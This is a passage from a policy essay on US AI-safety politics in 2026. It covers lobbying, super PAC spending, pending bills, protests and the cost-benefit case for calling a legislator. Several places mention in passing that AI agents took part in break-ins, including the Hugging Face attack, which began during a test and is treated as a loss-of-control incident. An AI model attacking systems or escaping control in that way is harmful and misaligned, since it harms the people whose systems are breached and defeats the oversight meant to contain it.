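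Coxon's warning of 8 September got a much faster response. He had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity to speak out. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. But the House had only four working days left before the election, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

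Some of the bills lawmakers promoted that week predated Coxon's post, so it can't have prompted them, though it probably drew attention to them. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a "kill switch" bill he had introduced in July. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had announced their ban on superintelligence on 3 September, five days before the post, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

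On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the leaders of the Senate. Their letter, on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), cites the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers. The groups asked for binding government standards, compulsory outside evaluation, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. All three measures appeared in a House draft eleven weeks later. The letter may have influenced the draft, but lawmakers may already have been inclined to include these measures.

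### Briefings and lobbying

The British campaign group ControlAI asks legislators for individual meetings, explains the danger of superintelligence, and invites them to back a public statement. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is a lot for a small group, but the two Houses of Parliament have roughly 1,400 members, and a politician gives up little by signing. A few months later, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* still described Britain as lacking even the most basic AI regulation.

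Companies also brief lawmakers. In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been quietly pitching a draft bill on Capitol Hill (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws.

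Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, and argues that it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. In June the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so officials already have some power in practice. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also considers the draft weaker than FRONTIER, but calls it "pretty reasonable" and says other frontier companies have done less. If Hashim is right, Anthropic, whose own staff had set off the alarm in September, was proposing a narrower power than the one already before Congress. Alarm can give well-connected insiders a chance to shape the response, and the resulting law may be milder than the people who raised the alarm wanted.

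### The October walkout

On 20 October people in more than 50 American cities joined a walkout to demand a moratorium on AI development, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which relays a report by France 24. The group Irreplaceable organised the walkout with partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Hubinger, Coxon and Amodei on the danger, and adds complaints about lost jobs, stolen work, climate damage and surveillance.

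Protesters who spoke to local reporters mostly raised complaints of the second kind. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, a student organiser complains about climate harm, classmates cheating with AI and a poor job market for programmers. The Denver rally was outside the Public Utilities Commission, and its organiser wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports that one organiser in Boston mentioned safety, while the president of a teachers' union called for "schools, not screens". A wide coalition brings more people to protests, but a legislator could satisfy many of them with a rule about data centres or classroom software.

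The walkout has had no obvious effect on Congress so far. A month later Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a federal AI safety law. Their statements, published by Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), cite break-ins by AI models and warnings from experts but not the protests. One day of marches is a small test, though, and in early December Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, according to AP. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws.

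A much smaller march in London in February had a similar mixture of aims. About 300 people attended at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a protest the previous summer. The organisers were PauseAI, which wants to stop frontier development temporarily, and Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how companies develop AI.

### Election money

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money to support or oppose candidates but may not donate to them. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First wants binding rules for frontier AI. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public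 First, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred the use of its donations for elections. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against particular candidates to make the industry's money a political liability.

Sources give different totals for spending by AI super PACs. Gage counts $72.3 million reported to the Federal Election Commission by 6 November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites $79 million across 68 seats. NDTV Profit's figures for the two main networks add up to at least $117 million, and Public First supplied its own figure. Part of the difference probably comes from what each count includes, such as races for state office. The table uses NDTV Profit for the first two rows and Gage for the last two.

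| Group | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won (85%) |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won (59%) |
| Tomorrow Together | – | All 6 candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | – | All 5 candidates it opposed lost |

These win rates are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. It lost all three of the competitive races that Gage lists, including one for a Senate seat in heavily Republican South Carolina. Public First's Democrats did well, but most of its Republicans lost. The last two rows show 11 defeats but only ten losing candidates, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats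 took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing to Democrats.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The campaign against Bores then angered OpenAI employees, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of giving Leading the Future a second $25 million. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The industry seems to have concluded that voters disliked its support.

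Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Public First backed Maloy, now the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, but she had already introduced legislation on evaluating AI for nuclear risks, so the group may have backed her because of her existing views. Still, Leading the Future has an easier task than Public First, because blocking a bill takes far fewer allies than passing one.

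### What is law and what is only proposed

The next table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Law | Large developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious incidents |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement of September | Internal and outside auditors assess safety |
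| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision since November | Independent organisations evaluate models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Developers need a licence before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies and apply binding standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill in committee | Companies keep the ability to shut systems down, and the Homeland Security Department can order them to |
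| Sanders–Casar bill | Unveiled in September | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI until a new department writes rules |

The state laws are the only binding rules here that deal with catastrophe. But according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California and New York define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, so a long series of smaller disasters might not count.

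The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This may put auditors into companies sooner than any bill would. But the companies have only promised to do this, so one could later dismiss its auditors without breaking the law.

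FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a drawback, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would come almost immediately.

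The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further. Companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing a model and get its approval before releasing the model to the public. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill's ban on superintelligence also covers systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or helping to design biological weapons. Read broadly, that might include some models already in use. When Amodei published his own legislative principles in November, Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar's bill has not become law, and even some campaigners have reservations about it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised him and Sanders for pushing Congress to act but wanted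 "a more measured approach".

Congress moves slowly even on less ambitious bills. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

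Some Democrats may be an obstacle too. Incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work. But more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, and Lieu has become the fourth-ranking House Democrat.

### Which pressure did the work?

Warnings, break-ins, anger about data centres and a Democratic landslide all came within five months, so the order of events can't establish what caused the bills, but it can rule out some causes. FRONTIER grew out of a 269-page draft from 4 June, before the Hugging Face attack and *Pacing the Frontier*. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft appears to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which must therefore be older. None of these measures can be a response to this summer's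 events.

The content of the bills is better evidence, because different kinds of pressure would produce different laws. After July, Representative Lori Trahan reworked FRONTIER to add audits and disclosure for AI that helps build its successors. SAFE AI would let the government limit the speed of progress. Insiders had asked for controls on both in *Pacing the Frontier* and in Amodei's essays, while few people who object to data centres mention either. The warnings therefore probably influenced the bills' content. Adam Schiff, the senator behind MONITOR, wrote in September that he had been hearing about a threat to humankind for years (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026), which suggests that earlier warnings mattered too.

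The June draft would for three years have overridden state laws on developing AI models, but none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws. Campaign groups had asked for this change in September, but the November election may also explain it. Trahan published her change on 19 November, about two weeks after her party won both chambers and no longer needed to offer Republicans as much.

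Data centres were the clearest AI issue on the ballot, and voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local measures. None of these measures concerned extinction or the safety of models. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Anger about data centres can still help a safety bill by making legislators afraid to side with the industry. It can also draw their attention away from safety. In the week after Coxon's warning, the only AI-related bill that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to the floor was about data centres.

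Congress also has a separate quarrel with the industry. The tense hearings of early December were about Nvidia's Huang. AP reports that the matter increased the sense of urgency about regulating AI, although it is unrelated to whether a model can escape control.

### The nuclear freeze as a precedent

Irreplaceable models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people gathered in and around New York's Central Park to demand disarmament and a freeze. That autumn voters backed the freeze in nearly every state that held a referendum on it, and in 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution. The Senate rejected the freeze, and President Reagan opposed it throughout. New American missiles arrived in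 Europe before the end of that year, and the freeze never took effect.

Irreplaceable says that experts called the nuclear freeze naive, a million people marched, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The historian Lawrence Wittner also credits the antinuclear movement with pushing Reagan towards arms control. Some evidence supports this view. Reagan sounded more conciliatory from early 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

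Others give the credit to Reagan's military build-up, which they think forced the Soviet Union to negotiate, or to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Reagan resisted one of the largest protests in American history, yet he won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. The movement may still have mattered by making arms talks politically attractive, but we cannot know what would have happened without it.

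On either reading, the movement did not get what it asked for, and the dispute is over whether it helped bring about something milder. If the precedent holds for AI, a campaign for a halt might lead to compulsory testing instead. A proposed ban can make an audit law look moderate, but it can also help opponents present every AI law as the first step towards a ban.

The freeze had advantages that an AI halt lacks. It applied to both superpowers from the start, whereas Casar says some people object to his bill because it would pause American development without an international agreement. Missiles and test explosions are also easier to detect than model training. And supporters of the freeze did not have to argue that nuclear weapons could destroy a city, because two bombs had already done so in 1945.

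### Do governments act only after a disaster?

People who work on AI risk call an incident a "warning shot" if it is serious enough to alarm governments but leaves them time to respond. Some doubt that any strong law will pass without one. The Hugging Face attack was a modest test of this idea. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* observes that this year's incidents intensified the debate over regulation, even though they caused no mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack, but the bill was still in committee four months later.

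Governments have also acted without one. The three states did, and so did the European Union, whose 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These laws mostly require disclosure and risk management, which are fairly cheap, and none of them stops a company from building a more capable model. Expensive restrictions seem to need stronger evidence of harm, though not always a death toll. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. They had a measurable sign of damage, and the prospects of finding substitutes were good. The break-ins are a sign of danger from AI, but nobody has a substitute for frontier models.

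Even a disaster may lead to less than campaigners expect. After the Bhopal gas leak, Congress passed a law in 1986 that made American companies tell nearby communities about their hazardous chemicals and plan for accidents. The law was useful, but it did not ban the chemicals.

A bill written soon after an incident can also fail to cover that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *frontier act section by section* (2026) lists loss of control as a critical safety incident under the July version of FRONTIER, so that bill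 might have covered the attack.

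## Whether one citizen's effort is worth making

Even if public pressure would make a good AI law more likely, it doesn't follow that any particular person should spend an evening writing to a senator. Pressure comes from large numbers of people, and one more letter changes almost nothing. The law would also protect everyone who never wrote. Someone who cared only about themselves would therefore leave the work to others, and if everyone did that, nobody would do it. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Governments get round it for street lighting and national defence by making people pay taxes, but they have no similar way to make people call Congress.

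### The reply from voting

Voting poses the same puzzle. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated how likely one vote was to decide the 2008 presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state would then end in a tie. The result was about 1 in 60 million on average, and about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

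Suppose that the better candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $100 better off. A selfish voter's expected gain is $100 divided by 60 million, far less than a cent. But the country as a whole would gain $30 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of that is worth $500. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan used this reasoning to argue that voting can be rational for people who care about others. The size of the country hardly matters. If *N* is the population, *b* the average benefit per person and *K*/*N* the chance of deciding the election, the expected benefit of a vote is

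(*K*/*N*) × *N* × *b* = *K* × *b*

A larger electorate makes a decisive vote less likely, but more people then benefit from it.

In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman published a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that supports the *K*/*N* assumption. Ord assumes only that the probabilities of the possible vote shares rise to a single peak and then fall. Suppose 300,000 people vote for a House seat and the underdog has a 20 percent chance of winning. The underdog would win with any of about 150,000 possible vote counts. If the most likely result has the favourite ahead, none of those counts is more probable than a tie, so the chance of a tie is at least 0.2 ÷ 150,000, or 1 in 750,000.

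The proof does not cover presidential elections, because the electoral college makes many votes nearly irrelevant. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) put the chance of a decisive vote at 1 in 2 million in Pennsylvania and practically zero in Oklahoma. The $500 figure also holds only if the voter knows which candidate is better. A voter who is right 60 percent of the time and wrong 40 percent contributes only $100, and one who guesses contributes nothing.

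Steelman, in *The Paradox of Voting*, argues that voting is not a duty, because one vote almost certainly won't affect anyone's well-being. He suggests spending the hour on volunteer work instead. He is right about the odds, but the calculation already accounts for them by dividing by 60 million. His point about volunteering is harder to answer, because an hour of volunteering may well do more good than a vote by someone unsure which candidate is better.

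### A million callers

The same reasoning applies to calling a member of Congress about an AI law. The numbers below are assumptions rather than estimates. Suppose that a million callers together raise the law's chance of passing by 1 percentage point, and that the law would lower every American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In a country of 340 million people, the law would save an expected 340,000 lives. The calls would therefore save an expected 3,400 lives, or 0.0034 per caller. At $10 million a life, each call is worth $34,000 to the country and a hundredth of a cent to the caller.

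These assumptions are generous. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is about a quarter of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, which is a lot to expect from one law. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Expected lives per caller | Value per call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0034 | $34,000 |
| Callers raise the law's chance by 0.01 points instead of 1 | 0.000034 | $340 |
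| The law cuts the risk by 0.001 points instead of 0.1 | 0.000034 | $340 |
| Both effects are 100 times smaller | 0.00000034 | $3.40 |
| The law has a 50% chance of being useless | 0.0017 | $17,000 |
| 60% chance that the law helps, 40% that it does equal harm | 0.00068 | $6,800 |
| 40% chance that the law helps, 60% that it does equal harm | −0.00068 | −$6,800 |

A call with a smaller effect may not be worth ten minutes of someone's time, but it isn't harmful for that reason. A call does expected harm only if the law is more likely to do harm than good, or if the law costs more than its benefits are worth. If a law costs the country $10 billion but cuts the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points, its benefit is $3.4 billion, and each call does $66 of expected harm.

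A safety law could also increase the risk, for example by driving AI development to a country with no rules. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, a caller who reads the bill and goes from 60 to 80 percent sure that it would help has tripled the expected value of the call, which is probably more than a second call would add.

One more call may also have a different effect from the average. If legislators give way once enough people have called, and nobody knows how many that is, each caller has a small chance of being the one who reaches that number, and the average is a fair guide. But an extra call achieves nothing if the legislator has already decided.

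### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested whether contact from constituents changes state legislators' votes. In 2011 Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole joined a campaign for a bill requiring Michigan schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and connected those who were willing to their legislator. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned each legislator to receive about 22, 33, 65 or no calls. They report in *Call Your Legislator* (2015) that legislators assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those assigned none. According to Bergan (2015), more calls had no additional effect, perhaps because state legislators hear from so few people on most issues.

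In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, Bergan found that e-mails supporting smoke-free workplaces raised legislators' support on critical votes by about 20 points. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that legislators received an average of only three messages, but that each represents only about 3,000 people. A member of the US House represents about 780,000, so the same share of constituents would be about 780 people.

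Contacting legislators may work partly because they often don't know what their constituents think. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. Alexander Coppock later claimed that the total effect was nearly twice as large because legislators had influenced one another, but he withdrew that claim in *Information Spillovers* (2016) after finding a coding error.

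Professional lobbyists did worse in a similar test. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two states and found no effect on legislators' public positions. In one experiment, support rose by about 4 points when the same information came from a legislative staffer instead of a lobbyist. The lobbyists made contact only once or twice about each issue, and much of their influence may come from long relationships, so the results don't show that lobbying is useless. Smith, a former Missouri state senator, found that contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial effect, while campaign donations had none that he could detect. His study was not an experiment, so constituents may have written more about bills that were already popular.

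A call to Congress about AI will probably achieve less than these experiments suggest. Few people were following the Michigan bill, and the parties had no clear positions on it. Bergan expects smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues, and AI is now heavily publicised, with millions spent by both sides. Members of Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and may receive 3,000 now, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, so a few dozen calls are much easier to overlook. Both of Bergan's experiments involved bills that came to a vote, while most of the AI safety bills are still in draft, under revision or in committee.

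*Writing Your Representatives* nevertheless gives a hopeful estimate of about 2.2 million messages to change the outcome of one vote in Congress, with a 90 percent range of 810,000 to 17 million. At the central figure, a message is about 45 times as effective as a call in the example above. But the estimate scales up results from two state experiments, each about a single issue, and according to the post it does not apply to campaigns of millions of people. It also depends on Congress holding a vote.

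### Protest

A protest can influence people who did not attend. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues studied the conservative Tea Party movement, which held more than 500 rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. They compared places where it rained that day with places where rain was equally likely but did not fall. Rain reduced attendance for reasons unrelated to local politics, so later differences between the places could show the effect of the rallies.

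Republicans gained about 12 votes in the 2010 House elections for each additional protester. Representatives from districts with dry rallies also cast about one more conservative vote in 2010, out of the 24 votes that a conservative group scored. When Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, none of those dates produced an effect as large.

The figure of 12 votes is still uncertain because, as Madestam and colleagues acknowledge, rain may also have reduced news coverage of the rallies. That would make each protester look more influential than they were. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, identifies 194 potential problems of this kind in studies that use weather to isolate an effect.

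Protests about AI also lack some of the Tea Party's advantages. Tea Party supporters mostly backed Republicans, and local groups had a year and a half to recruit before the election. The October walkout took place two weeks before an election, and many voters trusted neither party on AI. Madestam and colleagues think personal contact within local groups was an important reason the rallies had lasting effects. If so, attending a march about AI matters more if the marcher then joins a group that keeps meeting.

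### One person's chance or the group's?

Each caller in the example has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting the law passed. If they all treated that chance as zero, nobody would call, just as nobody fires in Kosonen's asteroid example. But together they have a 1 in 100 chance of success, so anyone who ignores tiny probabilities should apply that rule to the group's chance, not each person's.

It doesn't follow that each person should act as though they controlled the whole group, because a caller decides about only one call, and most of the others will call or stay silent regardless. Considering the group's chance also can't make a bad bet good. If a million people each buy a lottery ticket, one of them may well win, but on average they still lose money. The group's chance is a reason to count each person's tiny probability of making a difference, but the expected benefit of a call still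 has to outweigh the time and effort it takes.

The caller's chance of making a difference is small mainly because many people share the work, whereas in Pascal's mugging the probability is tiny because the mugger's story is absurd. But a caller can easily be wrong about whether such a small effect helps or hurts. A rude or badly informed call might make a legislator less sympathetic, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

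### Fairness, duty and consent

Some reasons for taking part don't depend on changing the result. If thousands of people give up their evenings to win a law that makes everyone safer, someone who wanted the law and stayed at home has taken advantage of them. This argument from fairness applies only to people who think the law is good, since someone who opposes it isn't free-riding by refusing to help.

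An act can seem wrong even if it neither helps nor harms anyone, though Steelman finds it hard to see how such an act could be immoral. Most people, for example, would blame a neighbour who cheated on a small tax bill, even though the government would never notice the missing money. They think people should follow rules they would want others to follow, and they would not want everyone to "leave it to someone else". Nor would they want everyone to drop everything and campaign about AI, because nobody would be left to do other important work. At most, there is a duty to do a reasonable share of public work, and someone who does that share at a food bank has probably met it.

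The right to consent supports the narrower claim that people are entitled to object to a risk others impose on them, whether or not anyone listens. This gives a citizen good grounds for speaking up even if the chance of success is nearly zero. But it doesn't oblige anyone to object, and someone who wants AI's medical benefits sooner has the same right to call and say so.

### What advocates ask for

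80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, suggests ways for people who are worried about AI to help if they can't work on it full time. They can tell friends and colleagues what they think, post about it, correct false claims online, and write to, call or visit their representatives. For contacting representatives, it recommends giving an address to prove that one is a constituent, explaining the concern in one's own words and making one specific request. The table compares common requests.

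| Request | Rough time | Evidence that it works | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a form letter | 2 minutes | Most congressional staff say such letters have some influence | It shows little commitment |
| Write a personal letter or call | 20 minutes | Two state experiments with e-mails and calls | Congress hears from far more people |
| Visit a representative | Several hours | Staff rate visits above letters and calls | Staff may exaggerate how much they listen |
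| Join a march | Half a day or more | The Tea Party study | AI campaigners have no party to support |
| Talk to friends or post online | Any amount | No experiment on AI like those with legislators | Friends may already agree |

80,000 Hours reports that more than 90 percent of congressional staff say a visit or personal e-mail would help sway an undecided member. *Writing Your Representatives* warns that such surveys may be unreliable, because staff have an obvious reason to say that they value constituents. Contact with politicians is common in general. The economist Lucy Page cites a 2018 survey in which 23 percent of Americans had contacted a politician within the past year. But offices may still hear from almost nobody on most individual issues, as 80,000 Hours says.

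A student writing in The Progressive asks readers to call their representatives and ask, "What is your plan for an AI catastrophe?" The question could make a legislator look into the subject, but an office can answer it without promising anything. Some form letters from campaign groups also express general alarm without naming a bill. The value of a call depends heavily on what the law does, so someone who has studied a bill should ask for a particular vote or amendment rather than leave the law's content to people with more access to the legislator.

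A safety bill will need at least four Republican votes in the Senate next year, so a call to an undecided Republican senator is probably worth much more than one to a senator who already supports the bill.

### Other uses of the same time

The $34,000 per call in the example is based on what Americans pay to prevent a death, but preventing a death costs much less elsewhere. If $2,000 worth of bed nets prevents one death from malaria, as in Wilkinson's example, then a call that saves 0.0034 expected lives does as much good as a donation of about $7. If the law would protect everyone in the world equally, the call would save 0.08 expected lives, as much as a donation of about $160. If the callers' influence and the law's effect are both 100 times smaller than assumed, the call does less good than a two-cent donation.

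For someone who has good reason to think a bill would help, a single call or personal letter is therefore a reasonable use of 20 minutes, and it seldom prevents them from donating or volunteering too. A whole day of calls is harder to justify, because additional calls had no measurable effect in Michigan and a day's wages could buy many bed nets. People with unusual influence are an exception, since someone who persuades 50 neighbours to call an undecided legislator may achieve far more than by making 50 calls alone.
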